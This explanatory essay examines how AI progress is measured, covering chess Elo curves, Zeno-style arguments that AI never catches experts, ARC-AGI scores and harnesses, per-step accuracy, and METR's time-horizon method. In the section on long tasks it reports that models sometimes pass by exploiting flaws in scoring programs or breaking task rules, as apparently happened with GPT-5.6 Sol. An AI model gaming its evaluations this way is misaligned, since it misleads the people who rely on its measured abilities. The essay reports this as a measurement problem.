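where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A program 400 points behind can expect 9 percent of the points, a program level with its opponent 50 percent, and a program 400 points ahead 91 percent. Suppose that a program starts 800 points behind a grandmaster and gains 50 points every year, while the grandmaster's rating stays the same.

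| Year | Program's rating relative to the grandmaster | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −600 | 3% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |
| 28 | +600 | 97% |
| 32 | +800 | 99% |

The program's expected score rises by 8 percentage points in the first eight years and by 52 between years 12 and 20. It follows the same S-curve that steady progress produces on a benchmark whose tasks are all equally hard.

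Real chess programs did improve about this steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best rating each year rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress. Part of it seems to have come from faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a strong new program.

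Andy Jones writes in his essay "Horses" that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes his passage in which a grandmaster goes from winning 90 percent of games against computers to losing 90 percent ten years later.

Jones's numbers are not quite consistent. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 rating points, so a program that goes from 10 percent to 90 must gain about 763. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years. After ten years, the grandmaster could still expect to score about a third of the points in their games. But Jones's general point still holds, because 15 years is short compared with how long computers had been playing chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of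 a human beginner to beyond the best humans.

People can easily misjudge their position during the crossing. Personal notes summarising Jones's essay on jzhao.xyz describe the trap as calibrating to the flat part of the curve. If a program is gaining steadily, a grandmaster who has won nearly every game against it for years mistakes that record for a sign of a wide and lasting lead.

People can also misjudge progress when programs and humans are about equally strong. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A commentary quoted in ArtsJournal's *Chess* later described an "unexpected equilibrium" between computers and grandmasters, since both were getting better. That equilibrium would have lasted if people had kept improving as fast as the programs. But if programs gain 50 rating points a year on their opponents, an even match becomes 81 to 19 within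 five years and 95 to 5 within ten. Results change fastest when the two sides are nearly equal, so a few close matches are weak evidence of a lasting balance.

The horses in Jones's title show even more clearly why judging the speed of progress by its effects can mislead. According to the jzhao.xyz summary, engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, but horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and then 90 percent of them disappeared within a generation. ArnoldIT dates the collapse in the United States to between 1930 and 1950.

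Something that improves by 20 percent a decade takes 38 years to double, which is very slow by the standards of AI. At that rate, engines would have improved by only 44 percent during the two decades in which the horses disappeared. The horses disappeared suddenly because engines became a cheaper way to pull things, which was what people wanted horses for. So neither a sudden effect nor a long period without visible effects is evidence of how fast a technology is improving.

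Jones fears that people will get less time than horses did, because Anthropic's Claude is automating his own job so fast. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how similar the thresholds are. Even in chess, computers overtook people gradually. At 50 points a year, a program passes an amateur rated 1,600 about 22 years before it passes a grandmaster rated 2,700. Most jobs also involve more than one kind of task. If a job consisted of ten tasks with the same threshold, a system would pass them all at the same time. If the thresholds were 200 points apart, a system gaining 50 points a year would pass one every four years and take 36 years to get from the first to the last.

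## Does AI keep halving the gap without ever arriving?

In the chess example, the programs kept improving while the grandmaster's rating stayed the same. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, thinks expert work is different because whenever AI masters a task, the people doing that work move on to something it can't yet do. In his view, AI therefore keeps closing the gap but never catches up.

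### Shipper's tortoise

Shipper's main example is a benchmark that Every built from one of its apps. He had "vibe coded" the app, meaning AI wrote it from his plain-English requests, and it kept breaking, so a senior engineer had to fix it. In the benchmark, an AI agent gets the broken version and has to rewrite it from first principles. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s, and Shipper guesses that AI will reach that level within a year.

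He doesn't expect this to leave senior engineers without work. Once anyone can order a rewrite, many more people will, and somebody will have to decide whether each one is worth doing, what to keep and how to move the existing data. Then Every would build a harder benchmark around those decisions, AI would start again near zero, and the cycle would repeat.

In Zeno's race, however, Achilles does catch the tortoise. If people have a lead of g, AI advances at speed v and people advance at speed u, the lead shrinks by v − u a year and AI draws level after

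g/(v − u)

years. Suppose that people have Shipper's 50-yard start and AI covers 10 yards a year.

| People's speed (yards a year) | Years until AI draws level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 50 |
| 9.9 | 500 |
| 10 | never |

People who advance at half AI's speed only double the time before it catches up with them. To stay ahead for good, they must advance at least as fast as AI.

A redesigned benchmark can show more of human experts' lead over AI even if that lead hasn't grown. Senior engineers, for example, were deciding whether to rewrite software long before GPT-5.5 came out. A benchmark built around that decision would measure a part of their lead that the old one missed.

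Shipper thinks people could keep pace because they can use AI too. Finding security holes in an operating system like macOS usually takes weeks or months. Calif, a small security firm, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find a serious one in five days. If an expert can always add something to what AI does alone, the expert and AI together will stay ahead of AI alone, however good it gets.

To measure how much the expert adds, someone could give the same unfamiliar tasks to AI alone and to experts using AI, and repeat the comparison with each generation of models. A steady margin would support Shipper, while a shrinking one would mean AI was catching up. His own benchmark comes close to one such measurement, because he grades AI against rewrites by two senior engineers who had used AI. If their scores are typical of senior engineers, their margin over GPT-5.5 alone was 25 to 30 points, and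 by Shipper's own guess it will be mostly gone within a year. He would then have to find a similar margin on the harder tasks.

The staff of almost 30 at Every say they have more work than ever. This is evidence of demand for their work, but it doesn't show how fast their abilities are growing.

By the end of the essay, Shipper himself calls the race "a confused thought experiment". He argues instead that a person will still have to choose what AI works on, unless AI systems start pursuing their own goals. That may be right, but it could be true even if AI did every task better than people, so it can't show that AI is progressing slowly or has far to go.

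### Problems that reveal themselves gradually

Steve Newman's finish line recedes for a different reason. People learn how far away it is only by getting closer.

Newman's main example in Second Thoughts is the self-driving car. Developers can't take a car onto real roads and learn about windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it can't cover enough miles to meet many fire crews until it copes with rubbish. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them, or that one car would drive into wet concrete. Cancer research also revealed new problems as it advanced. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers realised that cancer was many diseases.

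Newman thinks this also explains why people keep changing their minds about what counts as intelligence. They once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess. Then programmers wrote good chess programs that did nothing else, which showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a journey looks 100 miles long, but every mile travelled reveals another r miles that nobody knew about. After x miles, the distance still to go is 100 − x + rx, which reaches zero when

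x = 100/(1 − r).

If each mile we travel reveals another r miles, a journey that first looks 100 miles long is actually 100/(1 − r) miles long. This is the same formula as for the sum of Achilles' catch-ups. The journey is 200 miles long if r is 0.5, and 1,000 if r is 0.9. Newman wrote that the finish line seems to recede "almost as quickly" as we approach it, which would make r slightly less than 1 and the journey very long but finite.

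So Newman's argument is a good reason to distrust early arrival dates, but it doesn't support Shipper's conclusion. The fire crews and traffic cones were problems from the start, and solving them didn't keep creating new problems at the same rate. Some hidden problems are also solved quickly. In 2023, Newman observed that AI succeeded mainly at tasks that needed no context and took a person only a few minutes. Rewriting a broken app is not that kind of task, and three years later GPT-5.5 scored 62 on it.

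### Three ARC tests

The ARC-AGI series is a good test of both arguments because its designers have redesigned it twice. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019. It consists of visual puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from examples. People find the puzzles fairly easy, but language models of the time solved almost none of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports human baselines of 97 and 98 percent.

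In March 2025, the ARC Prize foundation, which now runs the series, launched ARC-AGI-2 with harder puzzles (ARC Prize, 2025). At least two people had solved each puzzle, but reasoning models scored in single digits and other language models scored zero. In March 2026, it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error (ARC Prize, 2026). People had solved all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1 percent. Weeks later, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

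The current scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.

| Test | Launch | Best AI score at launch | Best AI score by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | almost none | 98.5% | about 5 years until reasoning models broke through |
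| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | single digits | 95.8% | under 15 months to reach 89% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | below 1% | 81.2% | not yet saturated after 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | March 2026 | no score | 100% | just over 5 months to reach 99.9% |

Shipper is right that people redraw benchmarks. ARC Prize, for example, plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. But all three ARC-AGI tests so far measured things ordinary people could already do, so AI scores fell back to near zero without people having to improve. The designers were finding gaps that already existed between people and AI, and AI has needed less time to close each one.

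ARC Prize also misjudged how long people would need fewer moves than AI to win its ARC-AGI-3 games. It expected people to keep this part of their lead even once AI could win. Before the launch, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

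But the falling times are weaker evidence of faster progress than they look. Few AI researchers paid attention to the first test in its early years, so part of those five years reflects a lack of effort. Since then, ARC Prize has offered large cash prizes and the big AI companies have published their scores. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq reached 75 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) took the result as a sign that developers were optimising for the test.

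The dates also depend on what counts as beating a test. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) says that models released in November and December 2025 saturated ARC-AGI-2. But that December, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a Poetiq system, which left plenty of room for improvement.

ARC-AGI-4 may be a different kind of test because, according to Faisal, it will require AI to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many people would find that hard too. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks, a low AI score would show at most that inventors are still ahead of AI, not that ordinary people are. The choice of topic may also be weak evidence that ARC Prize is running out of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

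### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The games and the model were the same, but the harnesses differed in what they let the model remember.

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long. This made a bigger difference than how hard the model thought:

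| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run, presumably because a model that doesn't retain its reasoning has to work out the game again before every move.

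OpenAI had already pointed out this problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and condensed history. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable, since people who use its products get those memory features.

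Both harnesses are legitimate. The standard one treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to how people use the models. But switching between them partway along a trend is a mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in July, a gain of 92 points in eight weeks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Progress was very fast even without the switch. The gain was 55 points on the standard harness and about 60 with memory features switched on for both models, though the second figure mixes public games with hidden ones.

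People can easily repeat the mistake with newer scores. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent in July and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent in November, without naming the harness. Faisal gives Fable 5.2 a standard score of 81.2 percent, so the change of harness probably accounts for about 17 points of the apparent gain.

A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent, even though people have solved all the games, because the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. If the hidden games are about as hard as the public ones, Astra beat the average tester on both harnesses.

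ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of real life does not.

### Shrinking gains and longer tasks

In another version of the halving argument, the goal is fixed but AI's gains keep shrinking. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of steps right, and its successors get 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent. The gains are 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, so progress seems to be dying out on a chart of accuracy. Each successor covers half the remaining distance, like Zeno's runner, and none will ever reach 100 percent.

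But most useful work takes many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake on one step doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps it completes half the time, we set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
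|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 5 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 27 | 8.8 |
| 98.75% | 1.25 | 55 | 18 |

Each time the error rate halves, accuracy rises by half as much as it did the time before, but the length of task the model can complete doubles, because the error rate limits how long a task it can finish. Going from 97.5 to 98.75 percent accuracy halves the error rate, just as going from 90 to 95 percent did.

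Shrinking gains don't guarantee longer and longer tasks, however. Suppose some steps are beyond the model, so its accuracy approaches 99 percent instead of 100. If it starts at 90 percent and covers half the remaining distance each time, it reaches 94.5, 96.75 and about 97.9 percent. These gains also halve, from 4.5 points to 2.25 to about 1.1, so the two sequences look much alike on a chart. But the length of task now rises from 6.6 steps to 12, 21 and 32, and can never exceed 69. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the error rate itself keeps halving, and near the top of a benchmark a few faulty questions can make that hard to determine.

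In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep going on long tasks. They wanted any failure to come from mistakes in carrying out the steps, not from ignorance or a bad plan, so they gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

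Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy then fell. Even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent per step. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though a single-step test would have shown little difference between them.

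The researchers then named many words at once and looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, couldn't manage four words, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are now old, but their results show that percentages can hide a large difference. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have got about 99.99 percent of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81 percent. The gap is less than a fifth of a percentage point, yet GPT-5 could handle a list about 18 times as long.

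### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes a model is equally accurate throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues found that the models answering without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers tested two explanations by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers.

When the researchers made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, at least for smaller models, so a long history was a problem in itself. When they put mistakes into the record, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they added more mistakes. They call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Making models bigger largely solved the problem with long histories but not self-conditioning.

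Self-conditioning doesn't make a perfect run less likely, because a model that hasn't made any mistakes has no mistakes to imitate. It matters in work where people can tolerate or repair a few errors, because each error makes the next more likely. Qwen3's reasoning models didn't have this problem. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones, perhaps because they worked through each turn from scratch.

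The formula can also underestimate a model because it treats any mistake as fatal. Programmers can often find and fix their errors, and so can an AI agent that runs its own tests. A model with 95 percent accuracy on each step that fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes would have an effective error rate of 0.5 percent. It would have a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 138 steps, instead of 13.5, with no improvement in its accuracy on a single step.

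The steps in real tasks also vary widely in difficulty, unlike the steps in adding up numbers. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. If AI gets one step of a 50-step job right only 40 percent of the time, it can't finish the job more than 40 percent of the time, however reliable it becomes at the other 49.

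## What does the length of the tasks AI completes show?

METR avoids the problem of uneven steps by timing how long people take to do each task. If skilled programmers need an hour for a task, METR treats it as a one-hour task, however many steps it has. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Because hours, unlike ECI points, are on a ratio scale, it makes sense to say that this horizon has doubled.

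METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known picture of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from single steps that take a person a second to projects that take 30 hours. These are typical:

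| Task | Time for a skilled human |
|---|---|
| Pick out the one file in a list of four that is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

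METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so they used their own estimates.

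An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools on a computer, then attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers chose a pass mark that represents human performance.

Next, METR fits an S-curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, the chance of success is

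p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 percent. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ho and colleagues used almost the same curve to compare benchmarks, but they estimated difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses the logarithm of human time. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks.

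The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues did this for models from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short, separate tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

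### Is 50 percent too low a bar?

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May 2026, alarmed many people online. Marcus then objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on a 50 percent success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He pointed out that models still had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80 percent success, and more at 95.

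METR's curve makes it possible to estimate how much difference the bar makes. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, according to METR (2026). METR put its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = β ln(h/t).

At 80 percent success, p/(1−p) is 4, so

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

At 95 percent success, p/(1−p) is 19, so

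t = 289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes.

The same calculation works for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave the model's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 3.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
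| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations from the curve and shouldn't be taken literally. They imply that Opus 4.5 was less reliable than GPT-5 on every task shorter than about 21 minutes, even though Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was twice as long. More likely, METR's data are too noisy to estimate each model's slope precisely.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found evidence for this when they reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted the curves to part of the data, and a single slope for all models predicted the rest better than a separate slope for each model. A METR researcher had found the same.

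A single slope makes the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons the same for every model. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If the ratio were 5 for Opus 4.5, its 80 percent horizon would be 58 minutes and its 95 percent horizon about 9 minutes, nearly five times the figure in the table.

Marcus is right that horizons are shorter at higher reliability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of almost five hours may be 95 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. But a shorter horizon can grow just as fast. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each model and found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon. At that rate, a horizon one-tenth as long would reach the longer one's current length in about two years.

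The two horizons can grow at different rates over shorter periods. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon gained two minutes. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, the 80 percent horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario. But METR's four-hour result for Claude Mythos came in May 2026, so the scenario was only a few months early on this measure.

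A 50 percent success rate can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task from the failing third therefore won't help, but someone who has learned which tasks the model can do will succeed with it much more than half the time.

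People also fall well short of 95 percent on METR's longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. A 95 percent bar would therefore hold AI to a standard that METR's human testers didn't meet, although they may have lacked time or familiarity that they would have had at work. Their results don't make software that fails about half the time acceptable.

METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and even a few broken tasks could make a 99 percent success rate impossible.

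### Horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set of 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table combines those results with two later ones. The Claude Opus 4.6 result comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview result comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
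|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
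| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The figures up to Opus 4.5 predate this fix. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction is roughly a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the intervals.

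The change of tasks had a larger effect on the trend. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. This made the trend steeper and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so measure a slightly different trend.

The choice of start date matters even more. The table's last two columns use the doubling times from the revised tasks. The final column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, if it grew at that rate from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

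| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

METR didn't remeasure the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns. The original paper's estimate of 207 days covered models up to early 2025, and adding models from later in 2025 shortened it to 196 days.

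Comparing only two models at a time shows why the start date has so much influence on the doubling time. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 151 days. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead gives 116 days, because the two versions had almost the same horizon and the later start leaves out eight months in which it barely changed. Starting from o3 gives 158 days. METR's trend lines use more models and are less erratic, but the line since 2024 still covers less than two years. A short doubling time since some chosen date is therefore weak evidence that the underlying trend has changed.

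### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

All of these figures assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, called METR's tasks admirable but its premise flawed, especially the decision to measure a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person weeks but is easy for a computer, while models have miscounted the letters in a word, a task that takes a person seconds.

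At least on METR's tasks, the time a task takes a human is a reasonably good guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that success fell fairly steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, and that this logarithm accounted for 83 percent of the variation in average success between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and also found that human time was a good guide to difficulty overall.

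One large exception was that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This affects the early part of the trend. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and Lee gives about 40 minutes for o1, which came out 21 months later. Most of that tenfold increase fell within the range where difficulty barely changes, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 both include this stretch.

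The flat stretch can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of an hour. From that model to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they argue that a doubling doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

Another objection, which Witkin makes in *Against the METR graph*, is that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. If they were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every task would look half as long as it should, and so would every model's horizon, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

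A bias that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, the recorded times might be right for short tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, so that a tenfold increase in recorded time is only a 6.3-fold increase in actual time. The true horizon would then double every 164 days instead of the measured 131. METR can't rule this out because it has few measured times for its longest tasks.

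### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50 percent point only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. It has few tasks that the best models usually fail. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original, but only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29 percent of all 228 tasks lacked a valid human time.

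Adding more long tasks helped at first. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But by February 2026, METR considered even the larger task set nearly saturated.

The same month, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and it gave many people the impression that progress was accelerating. However, the interval around the estimate ran from 5 hours, slightly below Opus 4.5's estimate, to 66 hours, about 12 times Opus 4.5's estimate. David Rein of METR warned that his colleagues really meant it when they called the measurement "extremely noisy".

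Kwa and colleagues argued that the slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR happens to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will hardly change. This argument is weaker for the longest tasks. Only the newest models have a realistic chance of completing them, so a mistake about those tasks moves only the end of the trend line, which changes its slope.

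METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, though models may well have kept improving beyond that length. Marcus's point about headroom is useful here. An 80 percent horizon of four hours is still well within the range that METR's tasks cover, so for the best models of early 2026, the horizon was easier to measure at this stricter success rate than at the lower one.

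Cheating is another source of uncertainty. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them.

METR's estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model broke the rules. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, which is equivalent to some 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

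### Messier work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete, a program can score the result, and the agent seldom has to deal with anyone else or take care to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources and conditions that change during the task, and counted how many each of their longer tasks had.

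Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest problems. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole than when it used an automatic test.

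The researchers also tested AI agents on a small number of real tasks from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these tasks as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. If the same ratio held more widely, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would correspond to 18 to 64 minutes of work for someone who already knew the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

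This gap may partly explain why Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports much shorter horizons for work inside AI companies. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The measured rate of progress depends on the benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspected that the difference came from SWE-bench's estimates of how long the problems take humans. Those estimates are for engineers who have had a few hours to get to know the code, and may understate how long the easy problems take an outsider. If so, the early models' measured horizons would be too short and the measured growth too fast.

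METR has since looked at fields beyond software and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differ greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model might then have a horizon of many hours in programming and a few minutes in another field, so no single time horizon describes AI in general.

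### Measuring beyond the original tasks

One way to avoid the shortage of long tasks is to measure money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. The budget covers computing power for experiments as well as labour.

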